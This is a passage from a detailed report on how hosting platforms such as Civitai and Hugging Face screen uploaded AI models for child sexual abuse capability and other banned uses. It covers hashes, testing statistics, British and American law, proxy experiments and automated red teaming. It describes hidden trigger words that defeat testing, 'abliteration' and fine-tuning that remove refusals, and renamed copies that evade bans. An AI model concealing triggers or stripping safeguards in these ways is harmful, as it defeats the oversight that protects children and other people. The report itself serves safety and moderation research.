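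When a model's page shows no sign of a problem, Civitai depends on users to report it. Reporting an image is simple, but reporting a model involves a longer form that requires evidence that the model produced the offending image. The requirement is understandable, because rivals and pranksters could easily abuse a site that removed models on request. But it also means that a report can succeed only after someone has generated an abusive image with the model, and if that image is CSAM, it is generally illegal to make or keep.

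### Blocking known files with hashes

After Civitai confirms that a model breaks the rules, it removes the file and adds its hash to an internal list so that nobody can upload the same file again. Portnoff and Simpson do not say which hash function Civitai uses, but SHA-256 is a common example of a cryptographic hash function.

The software reads the file as a string of bits and pads it to a whole number of 512-bit blocks. It starts with a fixed 256-bit value and mixes the first block into it to produce a new 256-bit value. It then mixes the second block into that new value, and so on through the last block. The final value is the hash, which people usually write as 64 digits and letters. It is the same length for a 25 MB adapter as for a 5 GB model.

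Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a change anywhere in the file affects every later step. For example, the SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the "h" changes only one bit of the input, but the hash then begins 185f8db3.

There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, so a harmless model has practically no chance of sharing one with a listed model by accident. If the moderators were right to list the original, a model with the same hash is almost certainly harmful too. Looking up a hash takes almost no time, so the check is easy to repeat. Civitai runs a daily job that compares the list with the models already on the site, because other users may have uploaded copies before anyone reported the first one.

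Hash matching misses altered copies, because any change to a file, even one that doesn't affect the pictures it generates, produces an unrelated hash. Recognising these copies requires comparing the weights.

Pictures can be matched less strictly with perceptual hashing, which gives similar values to images that look alike. Civitai was seeking a licence for Microsoft's version, PhotoDNA, which would let it check images on the site against a list of known CSAM from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material. This would help check the pictures on a model's page but would not identify the model itself.

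A platform can also check models against another organisation's list. Thorn keeps hashes of models that it has verified as optimised for AIG-CSAM, for instance because someone fine-tuned them on CSAM. Invoke uses the list to block uploads and to re-check models that its customers have already uploaded. Invoke reports no matches on its hosted service. Because the check finds only exact matches, this could mean either that nobody tried to upload such a model or that people uploaded versions that weren't on the list.

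### Civitai's figures

Civitai reported the following totals, counted from when it joined the child-safety commitments:

| What Civitai counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Models taken down after it discovered they could produce AIG-CSAM or other child sexual exploitation material | 282 |
| Models optimised to produce AIG-CSAM, removed from the collection | 258 |
| Blocked attempts to upload a model optimised to produce AIG-CSAM | 380 |

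Child sexual exploitation material is a wider category than CSAM and may include pictures of clothed children in sexualised poses. Of the 282 models, 15 later returned to the site with mitigations.

These numbers should not be added together. A model optimised to produce AIG-CSAM is also capable of producing it, so the 282 may already include most or all of the 258. The number of different models removed could be anywhere from 282 to 540. The 380 are attempts, and one user repeatedly submitting the same file could account for many of them.

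Civitai also doesn't say how many models users uploaded in the same period, and nobody knows how many harmful ones remained on the site. The 282 models removed would be 94% of the harmful ones if there were 300 in total, but only about 9% if there were 3,000. A higher number of removals next year could mean either that the moderators had improved or that there were more harmful models.

Users submitted 13,156 reports about model violations related to CSAM or child exploitation, about 47 for each of the 282 takedowns. Some were presumably duplicates, and others may have been mistaken or lacked enough evidence. Someone still had to handle a large number of reports to find a few hundred models.

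### Models that Civitai runs or trains itself

Civitai also lets people generate images with some of its hosted models on its own computers, where it has much more control. It filters prompts and scans outputs with its own detectors, which it says are 75% to 80% accurate, and human reviewers check what the software flags. This process identified 191 instances of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AIG-CSAM), all of which Civitai reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

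Civitai also tries to remove the dangerous concept from the model. The technique, which its inventors call a semi-permeable membrane, uses a very small adapter that suppresses a chosen concept and is meant to leave the model's other abilities alone. Civitai can keep the adapter active whenever it runs the model itself. Someone who downloads the original model can run it without the adapter, so Civitai restricts certain models to hosted generation. It wants to build the protection into every model on the site, but by April 2025 it had done so for only one series. Civitai's figures don't show how often the technique fails.

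Civitai has the most control over adapters it trains itself. Its training service makes LoRA adapters from users' pictures, so it can inspect the training data. It reports that it reviewed every dataset, using metadata, Hive's tools and human moderators, and found 74 instances of CSAM. If a dataset depicts any minors, a further review checks it for adult sexual content, because a model might combine the two. Inspecting the data gives a platform about the best evidence it could have of what an adapter is trained on, without relying on the user's honesty. But these checks don't cover adapters that people train at home and upload as finished files.

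### Assessment before hosting

The eleven companies signed principles that include a commitment to minimise the hosting of third-party models that generate AIG-CSAM. Google, whose cloud business offers customers other companies' models as well as its own, cites its policies in the report, including a rule against using its cloud services for child sexual exploitation. It also describes internal tests and gradual releases for its own models. It mentions no check of third-party models before customers can use them, though it may have one that it didn't describe. Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for film studios, says that it assesses every outside model for child-safety and other ethical problems before using it. That promise is much easier to keep for a company choosing tools for its own staff than for a site open to everyone.

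Portnoff and Simpson list three measures as not yet implemented at Civitai: assessing new models for CSAM capabilities before hosting them, assessing the models already on the site, and adding mitigations to those with such capabilities, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its many derivatives. Civitai's model pages also have no section on child safety. The company was considering requiring uploaders to confirm that they had cleaned their training data, but a dishonest uploader would confirm this falsely.

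Civitai acknowledges that without formal stress testing it may be slow to detect harmful models, and it blames the lack of automated technology for assessing them. It had experimented with using a dedicated cluster of graphics processors to run a fixed set of prompts through each model, and software to classify the resulting images. The company didn't have enough hardware to test its whole collection this way, but it expected to launch a beta version later in 2025. However, if a prompt testing whether a model could produce CSAM succeeded, Civitai's own computers would have produced the illegal image.

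## Why testing by hand cannot cover the uploads: the arithmetic

Testing every upload by hand would take very many reviewers. A large company could probably hire enough for a basic test, but the reviewers would learn surprisingly little about a model from a clean result.

### A manual test

Suppose a platform bans models of real people, and a tester has to decide whether a new adapter depicts one. The tester loads the adapter with its base model and chooses some prompts that follow the uploader's description and, in case the description is wrong, others that ask for portraits in various settings. Each prompt needs several images, because a different random start gives a different picture. The tester looks at every image and, if a face seems faintly familiar, rewords the prompt to bring it out more clearly, generates more images and looks again.

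Finally, the tester records a judgement, along with the file's hash, the base model, the settings and the prompts, so that a colleague can repeat the test. After a clean test the record might read "no real person recognised in 200 images from 40 prompts". Shortening this to "depicts no real person" would claim more than the test has established.

### Hours of inspection

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 models a day and tests each one with 40 prompts and 5 images per prompt. That makes 200 images per model, or 2 million a day. If a reviewer spends 5 seconds on each image, inspection takes about 2,780 hours a day, or 347 eight-hour shifts. Covering those shifts every day of the year requires nearly 600 reviewers if each works 220 days. This estimate excludes the time spent choosing prompts, rewording them and writing up the results.

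The 10,000 is a round number, but published counts give some idea of the real rate. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report, the site grew from 2.43 million public models to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day. Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 3,192,960 in late October, so the pace has hardly changed since. The estimate of 3,800 to 5,300 a day for early 2026 came from combining two separate counts and now looks too high, so the apparent doubling in pace probably didn't happen.

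Net growth understates the number of model uploads, and counts of new repositories overstate it because they include datasets and applications. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a news report from December, reports about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of the year, or 6,600 a day. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reports one every seven seconds, or 12,300 a day. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they count different things, for example if only one includes private repositories. The number of new models is probably between 2,500 and 12,300 a day.

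Civitai may face a similar load. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite its report that users trained hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month. Even 200,000 a month would be about 6,700 a day, though users may never publish many of them.

The number of images per model matters even more than the upload rate:

| Models a day | Shifts a day, 10 images per model | Shifts a day, 200 images per model |
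|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4 | 87 |
| 6,600 | 11 | 229 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 347 |
| 12,300 | 21 | 427 |

A small team could cover four shifts a day. Even 87 shifts a day seems affordable for Hugging Face, which Nvidia was to buy for $12.9 billion. Reviewers could also work faster by looking at a page of thumbnails at once. At one second per image, the 347 shifts would fall to 69.

The same assumptions would be too optimistic for language models, since few people can read and judge a long answer in five seconds. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that qualified reviewers may be scarce for subjects such as biological weapons, and that reviewing harmful material can be psychologically damaging. Still, labour is mostly a matter of money, and a platform that can't afford enough reviewers can check fewer images.

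### What a clean result rules out

Looking at fewer images weakens the conclusion by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose each image a model generates has probability p of containing prohibited content, independently of the others. Each image is then clean with probability 1 − p, so all n images are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

A clean run is weak evidence against any value of p that would often produce one. By the usual convention, the tester rules out only values that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The values that remain satisfy

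(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05

Taking the n-th root of both sides and rearranging gives

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper bound at 95% confidence. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

With 200 clean images, the bound is about 1.5%. With 10 it is 26%, so the four-shift team in the table could pass a model that produces prohibited images a fifth of the time. To exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean images. Inspecting these at 5 seconds each would take almost 42 hours per model. For 2,500 models a day, the platform would need about 13,000 shifts a day.

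Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 can matter for a popular model, because a million pictures will include about 100 prohibited ones. A platform might accept that for mild nudity but not for anything involving children.

A small sample can easily miss something rare. In the experiment by Kale and colleagues, blondes in glasses appeared in about 0.1% of images under ordinary sampling, so a tester who generated 200 images would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

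Even the 1.5% bound is optimistic, because 5 images from the same prompt aren't fully independent. In the extreme case, each prompt either always produces the prohibited content or never does. The extra images then add no information, so the tester has 40 observations instead of 200, and the bound rises to 7.2%. It rises further if the reviewer overlooks some of the prohibited images.

The 95% confidence level means that if 100 uploaded models each produce prohibited images 1.5% of the time, about five of them will pass the 200-image test by chance. A platform that tests thousands of models a day will therefore routinely pass some harmful ones, even if its reviewers make no mistakes. A clean result also doesn't mean that a model is 95% likely to be harmless.

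A good red-teamer may do much better than these numbers because they follow up near misses instead of drawing prompts at random. They can find in an afternoon what random prompting would miss for months. But if they find nothing, the formula no longer applies. They chose their prompts on hunches, so the result can't be used to estimate how often other people's prompts would succeed.

### Unknown trigger words

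The probability p depends on both the model and the tester's prompts. If the tester draws prompts from a list of ordinary requests, 30,000 clean images show that prohibited content is rare in response to such requests. They are very little evidence of what happens when someone types a word that isn't on the list.

This matters because many adapters have trigger words, usually for innocent reasons. An invented word has no earlier meaning to the base model, so the adapter can attach its subject to that word without affecting anything else. Yuan and colleagues collected metadata for 100,200 LoRA adapters on Civitai. Most listed no trigger words, and some of the rest used invented ones. The example pictures may not help either, since many uploaders provide fewer than ten.

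An adapter might produce prohibited images almost every time a user types one invented word, and never otherwise. Someone who knows the word needs one attempt, but for everyone else p is zero, so the 30,000-image test finds nothing however carefully the reviewers look. Trying each of the roughly 11.9 million possible strings of five lowercase letters once, at 5 seconds per image, would take more than 2,000 shifts for this one adapter, and the trigger might be longer or consist of several words.

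Most adapters probably don't behave so neatly. Yuan and colleagues trained some of their test models with triggers unrelated to the subject, and simple prompts still often produced the subject, perhaps because the models had memorised it strongly. But they did not train those models to hide anything. They treat deliberate concealment as a separate problem and say that nobody can yet reliably detect hidden prompt triggers. Manual testing is therefore a reasonable way to find subjects that leak into ordinary images, but not those that somebody has carefully concealed.

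### Combinations of adapters

So far the tester has examined one adapter at a time, but Yuan and colleagues report that users increasingly load several together, for example one for a character and another for a drawing style.

With two adapters loaded, each weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ are strengths that the user chooses. The corrections simply add, but their effects on the picture don't, because each layer of the network transforms the result of the one before in a nonlinear way. A tester can't work out what the pair will draw by looking at what each adapter draws alone.

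The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of adapters. A set of 1,000 adapters contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. The 200-image test would take about 35 shifts for the adapters alone and more than 17,000 for the pairs. Trying each adapter at five strengths would give 25 versions of every pair, or about 12.5 million tests. The same 1,000 adapters also form about 166 million groups of three. The 63,288 adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues form about 2 billion pairs.

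These totals exaggerate the problem somewhat. Adapters for different base models usually don't work together, and a watercolour style doesn't need to be tested with every cartoon animal. A platform could sort its adapters by subject and test only the worrying combinations. If 50 of the 1,000 adapters produced adult sexual content and 20 depicted real people, the platform would have 1,000 pairs to check instead of 499,500.

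But to sort the adapters, the platform must already know what each one depicts, which is what the manual test was supposed to establish. The base model may also supply one of the ingredients, so a single adapter can be enough. And users can combine an adapter with a file the platform has never seen, either from another site or trained at home. Yuan and colleagues leave auditing several adapters together to future work. Checking each file is still worth doing, but it doesn't establish that what people make from the files will be acceptable.

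### New versions

A test result applies only to the exact files the tester loaded. When the maker uploads new weights, the adapter may have gained or lost a subject, so the earlier result is at best weak evidence of how the new version behaves.

New versions are common. Protect AI's scanning totals for Hugging Face imply an average of about three versions per repository. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) calls frequent updates critical for staying relevant and says organisations that stop developing their models soon lose ground to those that continue.

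If every version needed a full test, the workload could roughly triple. But many updates change only the description or another supporting file, and a platform can identify these updates by comparing hashes of the weights. It needs to repeat the test only when the hashes change, though even a trivial edit to the weights will change them.

Results can also go out of date even if the file doesn't change. An adapter for one base model will often work with other people's modified versions of that model, and a new version may add a capability that the original lacked. A moderator may also learn a trigger word from a user's report and want to try it on thousands of adapters that have already passed.

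### Testing only popular or suspicious models

Much of this arithmetic assumes that a platform treats every upload alike, but it doesn't have to. 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of model repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 models, and 50 reviewers could run the 200-image test on all of them in roughly 31 working days.

Keeping up afterwards would be easy, because if 1.5% of 2,500 new models a day become popular, the platform has fewer than 40 a day to test. With about 20 shifts a day, it could inspect 3,000 images from each, which lowers the bound from 1.5% to 0.1%. It could also test models whose titles, tags or sample pictures look suspicious, and still employ far fewer people than a uniform test would need. This is a better use of reviewers than inspecting ten images from every upload if the aim is to find openly described models and protect the most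 users.

A reviewer who waits for a model to climb the download rankings may reach it after most of the people who want it already have it. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A platform can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A platform could reduce the delay by capping downloads until it has tested a model. According to the summer figures, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads in total. The spring report put the share at about half, so the two may have counted differently. With a cap of 200, about 14% of models would need a test, or 360 a day at the lower upload rate, which is about 13 shifts of work. The true number would be higher, because some recent models will pass 200 downloads later. Up to 200 people could still download a harmful model before anyone tested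 it.

The harm a model does is also only loosely related to how often it is downloaded. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe offenders who fine-tune models to depict particular children, including survivors of abuse. Such a model can do great damage with one user, as can an adapter trained on photographs of a former partner, and neither is likely to appear in a list of popular models. Download counts are an imperfect measure even of human interest, because automated systems inflate them for small models and reuploaded copies divide one model's audience among several pages.

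Choosing suspicious-looking models to test could catch some of these, but not the ones whose uploaders have disguised them. Users copied banned celebrity models to Hugging Face under generic names, and a reviewer working from titles would have passed over them.

Testing a random sample of the remaining models would at least let the platform estimate how many failures its selection misses. The zero-hit formula works here too, with models in place of images. If 300 randomly chosen models all pass, the platform can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the rest would fail the same test. But 1% of 2.9 million is still 29,000 models, and the estimate leaves out models with problems the test can't detect.

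### What more staff or automation would change

A bigger budget would remove the labour limit on basic testing. Software could also rerun a fixed set of prompts whenever a model's weights changed, so testing new versions would take computing time instead of reviewers' time. If the platform ran these tests before releasing each model, it would no longer have to wait to see which models became popular before choosing which ones to test.

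More images would tighten the bound on ordinary prompts, but because the bound is roughly 3/n for n images, making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many images. That workload is tolerable for a few dozen models a day but very heavy for thousands.

Software can also search for prompts, but someone has to specify the target first. The search methods that Yuan and colleagues tried took about 16 to 34 minutes to check one celebrity model for one person. At 2,500 models a day, that would occupy between 27 and 58 machines like theirs around the clock. Checking every model separately for 1,000 people would require between 27,000 and 58,000 machines, and would still not protect a private individual who wasn't on the list.

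Hidden triggers and unforeseen combinations of files would be hard to find even with unlimited staff. More tests help only if they include the right word or the right pair of files, and a platform has no list of either. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that output-based auditing can't be the only check before distribution. For CSAM, more staff wouldn't help even with the easy cases, because running the test is generally a crime.

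## What testers may lawfully do, and experiments with stand-in concepts

A company can test whether its language model will write malware by asking it to. Kale and colleagues note that such examples are legal to make and that leading AI labs do make them. In the United States, however, intentionally generating CSAM is illegal even to test a model's safety, so a test that finds the capability is itself a crime. Automating the test doesn't make it legal, because someone still has to start the software in order to produce the image.

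### Who may hold, train on or generate CSAM

Kale and colleagues summarise the rules, mainly from an American point of view:

| | General public | AI companies | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on CSAM | No | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

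Hosting platforms count as AI companies here. They can get hashes from a hotline such as NCMEC and compare them with the pictures on their sites. In some cases they may also extract embeddings from CSAM detected on their own services. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Similar images get similar lists, so a company can use embeddings to train a classifier that recognises new abuse images. A company needs a partnership with a hotline or the police to work with the images directly.

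These exceptions help a platform recognise abusive images, but not abusive models. Even a good classifier could assess a suspicious adapter's images only after the platform had generated them, and the ban on generating CSAM has no exception for companies.

Hotlines can legally store CSAM, train detectors on it and give other organisations limited, secure access for building detection tools. They probably know more than anyone outside the police about what offenders make. But they can't generate CSAM either, so they can't test a model by prompting it.

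Law enforcement is allowed to do everything in the table, but Kale and colleagues warn that police forces may lack the budget or technical expertise to assess models. Even a well-funded force would have higher priorities than testing a few thousand hobbyists' adapters a day.

The restrictions also make it hard to compare detection tools. In other areas of AI safety, researchers publish standard test sets and others report results on them. No such dataset exists for CSAM because the people who would use it can't legally have it, so a platform choosing between two vendors' detectors has no public benchmark to consult.

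### The new British offence

Making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in the United Kingdom, but a model built to produce it was not, according to the government's May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The factsheet describes offenders who train models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of one child, and sell the models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, found a web page with links to models depicting 128 named victims.

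To fill this gap, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning something "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. The generator can be a program, a file or an online service, so a LoRA adapter could qualify. The maximum sentence is five years.

The words "made or adapted" point to models specialised for creating CSAM. An ordinary image generator was not made for that purpose, even if somebody could misuse it, and the factsheet confirms that the government is targeting people who optimise models to create CSAM, not AI developers in general.

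The image-generator offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it takes effect in England and Wales only on a date that a minister sets by regulations, and the versions for Scotland and Northern Ireland start separately. Ministers have since brought other parts of the Act into force. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reports that offences concerning certain pornographic images took effect on 6 November. It is therefore uncertain whether the image-generator offence was also in force by December.

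Once the offence comes into force, it can apply to hosting platforms, but the Act gives them considerable protection. A platform does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removed it promptly after finding out. The offence also does not require platforms to screen uploads.

A hosting platform also lets people download the files it stores. If a court treated this as supplying the model, the platform might need a different defence, and would have to prove that it neither knew nor had cause to suspect that the file was a CSA image-generator. A warning from an automated screen could plausibly give it cause to suspect, even if the screen is often wrong. A platform that screens uploads would therefore need to decide in advance how to respond to warnings, since leaving a flagged model available would be risky. This creates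 an awkward incentive not to screen, because a platform that doesn't screen has fewer warnings to explain.

The Act covers British companies acting abroad as well as at home. It's less clear how a court would apply it to an American platform that stores its files elsewhere but has users in Britain.

### Permission to test in Britain

The same Act lets ministers create legal defences for authorised testers. It covers investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material (harmful specialisation) and testing whether it can create such material (capability). The defences could apply to offences including making or possessing indecent images of children, possessing a CSA image-generator, and creating fake intimate images of adults. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it.

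This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anybody until ministers make regulations and then authorise particular testers. The Act sets no deadline for either step. It is uncertain whether anyone had an authorisation by December, so a company can't treat the power itself as permission.

The government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and charities such as the IWF as examples of possible testers. The Act doesn't limit authorisation to these groups, so a hosting platform could presumably be eligible. But the defences would apply only to the British offences the Act lists, so an American company running the same test on computers in the United States would still be breaking American law.

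Authorisation could also matter to researchers who never generate an image. To train a detector for harmful adapters, they need examples of harmful adapters, and once the new offence begins, keeping those files in Britain will generally count as possessing CSA image-generators. The Act has a defence for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the defendant has to prove it, so a university might reasonably want authorisation beforehand.

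### Nudification tools and guidance for hosts

Britain has a separate offence, in force since 29 June 2026, of making, adapting or supplying a tool that creates fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. Liability depends on whether a reasonable person would consider that someone was making or supplying the tool for that use. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it without the subject's consent. Hosts have the same protection for files that users upload. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police non-statutory guidance on the offence.

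This offence does not cover possession, so a platform doesn't commit it merely by keeping a suspected nudification tool for examination. A tester can avoid using a real victim by starting with a picture of an invented adult, as AI Forensics did. This doesn't work for children, because the British law on CSAM also covers computer-generated images that look like photographs.

Since the same date, online services regulated by Britain's Online Safety Act have had to run systems designed to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's report. This duty concerns the images, so it wouldn't by itself require a platform to remove the model that produced them.

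The IWF has urged European Union lawmakers to act after finding more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Platforms also have voluntary guidance. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol on AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse, written with the UK AI Security Institute. The protocol covers stages from model training to hosting and moderation, and Thorn describes it as a roadmap for developers, "model hosting services" and others. It expands the Safety by Design principles that Civitai had already signed. Thorn also wants it to lead to technical standards that outside auditors can check.

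The announcement doesn't specify what a host should do with each upload. In any case, a charity and a research institute can't exempt anyone from criminal law, so the protocol doesn't give hosts permission to run a test that would otherwise be illegal.

### Harm to the people who look

Even with legal permission, somebody might still have to look at the results. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues warn in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. The emotional toll is well documented among content moderators, police officers and data labelers, they write.

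There is less evidence about red-teamers, and the researchers list the effect on them as an open problem. Their work might be harder than a moderator's in one respect, because they have to think of ways to produce the material and keep trying until one works, rather than only review what other people have made. But a small team of testers might see far fewer images than a moderator does. The evidence from other jobs is a good reason to expect serious harm, but it isn't enough to predict how many testers would suffer it.

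Reviewers could see many abusive images if a platform relied on people to inspect every upload. At 5 seconds per image, a reviewer sees 5,760 images in an eight-hour shift. If one in a thousand were abusive, the reviewer would see about six in a shift and more than 1,200 in a working year.

Software can reduce this exposure. Some review tools blur images, and researchers have proposed automated systems for finding harmful prompts. But offenders quickly find new ways around safeguards, and Kale and colleagues think text-to-image models still need human red-teamers because unusual prompts so often defeat the models. They add that measuring how well protective features such as blurring work would require studies with the companies and people who do the testing.

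### Experiments with proxy concepts

Researchers who can't test for CSAM can study a proxy, a lawful and harmless concept that resembles the real target in some relevant way. According to Kale and colleagues, AI developers say they either use proxies or avoid this kind of testing entirely.

Kale and colleagues ran one of several experiments testing whether a model can combine two things that appear only separately in its training data, in this case blond hair and glasses. They used CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and the models combined the two once the training data included enough pictures of people in glasses.

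Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to the real case, using images of children, with glasses standing in for nudity. According to Kale and colleagues, the text-to-image models in this experiment could still generate children wearing glasses after 94% of the images of children had been removed.

Removing 94% of the pictures of children from a large dataset can still leave many. If the dataset started with a million, 60,000 would remain. In the experiments by Kale and colleagues, a few hundred pictures of people in glasses were enough for the models to produce the combination at least occasionally. The two studies used different models and data, so their thresholds may differ. But if a model needs some minimum number of examples, the number left after filtering matters more than the percentage removed.

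These results refute the argument that a model can't produce CSAM if its training data contained none, because blondes in glasses are a counterexample. Even if an uploader truthfully says they trained an adapter only on lawful pictures, that doesn't establish that the adapter is safe.

The rates that Kale and colleagues measured for glasses don't show how easily a model can produce CSAM. CSAM could be harder to produce, because glasses cover a small part of the face and look much the same on everyone, whereas sexual content involves the whole body, and children's bodies have different proportions from adults'. It could also be easier, because popular base models have trained on far more varied pictures than a small model trained only on celebrities' faces.

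A model's failure to produce a proxy combination would be even less informative. If a developer filtered its data so thoroughly that its model could no longer draw children wearing glasses, the model might still be able to combine children with sexual content, and the developer couldn't lawfully check.

AI's ability to produce CSAM is already established without proxy experiments. The factsheet reports that the IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. Proxy experiments are useful for studying how a model acquires such an ability, which a finished image doesn't show. Some offenders fine-tune models directly on abuse imagery, and those models need not have combined separate concepts. In a proxy experiment, researchers choose the training data, so they know exactly what the model has and hasn't seen.

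A platform could use the same idea as a test by checking separately whether a model can draw clothed children and nude adults. Both checks can be lawful, but many general-purpose base models can draw both, so the test would flag a large number of harmless adapters along with the harmful ones.

Proxies can also help researchers develop detectors. Africa and colleagues, for example, use age as a proxy when analysing adapters' weights. If a detector works on several very different proxies, there is more reason to hope that it will work on CSAM, but the best evidence comes from testing it on real CSAM adapters. Lawful access to such adapters is very unusual, though Suriyakumar and colleagues had it for one study.

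### Whether existing methods or new laws would be enough

Kale and colleagues consider the objection that child safety needs no new technical approach, only stronger and more consistent use of existing ones. They accept that filtering data, testing models and monitoring their use are also the main tools against disinformation, extremist content and NCII. But they reply that the legal and ethical restrictions around CSAM create extra obstacles, some of which require entirely new techniques.

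The objection is right about much of what currently goes wrong. Kale and colleagues themselves write that simple text searches easily find nudifying applications, yet sites mostly fail to remove or demote them. A shared list of hashes would also have helped Hugging Face recognise exact copies of the celebrity models that Civitai had banned. These measures need no scientific breakthrough, but they would miss a new adapter with a bland name. The established test for such an adapter is to prompt it, but doing so to test for CSAM is illegal, so more consistent testing is not a lawful solution.

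Another objection is that society should concentrate on education, victim support and platform liability, because too much faith in technical safeguards could draw attention away from the causes of abuse. Some might go further and argue that changing the law would make new technical methods unnecessary. Kale and colleagues answer that legal and technical work have to go together. They want vetted institutions to have a secure, limited way to test models for CSAM capabilities, and they want lawmakers to create liability for intentionally developing or distributing models built to produce CSAM.

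Britain's new testing power could provide such a route, but prompting would still be a poor way to check every upload. Authorised testers would need time for each model and would have no way of knowing a hidden trigger word. Each successful prompt would also create another abuse image, possibly of a real child. Even if that were legal, it would be hard to justify for thousands of models a day. Testing a few hundred carefully chosen models would be much easier to defend, and the results could show how often a screen that generates no images is right about whether a model can produce CSAM.

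## Tests written and graded by software

Software can run a prompt-and-output test without a person. One program writes the prompts, the uploaded model answers them, and a second program, called the grader, scores each answer. In more elaborate versions, the first program uses the scores to choose its next prompts. For language models, both programs are usually language models too. For image generators, the grader is typically an image classifier.

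Suppose a platform bans models built to help with fraud. The first program writes 50 requests to test for this, and the uploaded model refuses 47 and partly answers three. The program then writes 50 more requests similar to those three, and repeats this process until the grader records a clear violation or the budget runs out.

Adaptive red teaming uses a model's responses to choose the next prompts, whereas a fixed benchmark gives every model the same prompts, which makes the results easy to compare. An auditing agent is a language model with a broader task. It questions the uploaded model without being told what is wrong with it, then lists behaviours that someone may have trained into it.

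### Fixed benchmarks

A platform can generate a benchmark from its own rules. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) presents software that turns a written safety policy into adversarial prompts. An AI rater, which Contreras validated against human judgments, then scores the models' answers. Across ten subjects, the 20 commercial models had average safety scores between 52.4% and 86.2%. Scores varied more by subject than by model, averaging 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on which subjects the policy covers.

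Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models closer to what a hosting platform receives. They ran 14 models from two families of small language models on Hugging Face, plus ten larger ones, on 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. Three judges labelled the answers by majority vote. Some prompts were harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

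In one family, the eight derived models scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official version they were compared with. Two lost 14 and 17 points, five lost between 1 and 6, and one gained 6. The model that lost 17 is the raw base model, which had no safety training but which Han and Takahashi count with the fine-tunes. Without it, the average drop is about 3 points. In the other family, the average safety score didn't fall.

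Someone had edited one of the eight models to stop it refusing requests. Its safety score fell by only 1.9 points, less than the score of a model trained for coding fell. Perhaps the edit didn't work well on such a small model, in which case the score is a better guide than the label. But a platform that searched for edited models by looking for large drops in this score would have missed it.

A platform also cannot test one fine-tune and assume that a similar one will behave the same way. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly after seemingly minor changes to the fine-tuning setup. They note that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a model's safeguards, so an uploader may remove them without knowing it.

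### Counting models whose safeguards are gone

Some uploaders remove the safeguards on purpose. They may fine-tune a model on examples that contain no refusals, or use "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress the internal pattern that leads to a refusal. Researchers have mostly counted these models using their names, their descriptions and the models they were derived from, and then tested a sample.

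The largest recent count comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for keywords and crawled the accounts of known makers, and found 17,727 candidate repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A language model rejected 30% of these as false matches and sorted the remaining 12,360. Of those, 3,471 were original modified models, 8,164 were compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers, and the rest were merged models and datasets.

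There are about 2.4 compressed copies for each original model, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. Removing an original leaves its copies online. A platform can't find them by looking up the original's hash, because compression changes the weights and therefore the hash. It would need to trace which model each copy came from.

Makers are also publishing more originals. The rate rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after November 2025, when a tool that automates the editing came into use. 10a Labs did not check the language model's sorting against human judgments or measure its precision and recall, so all these counts are approximate.

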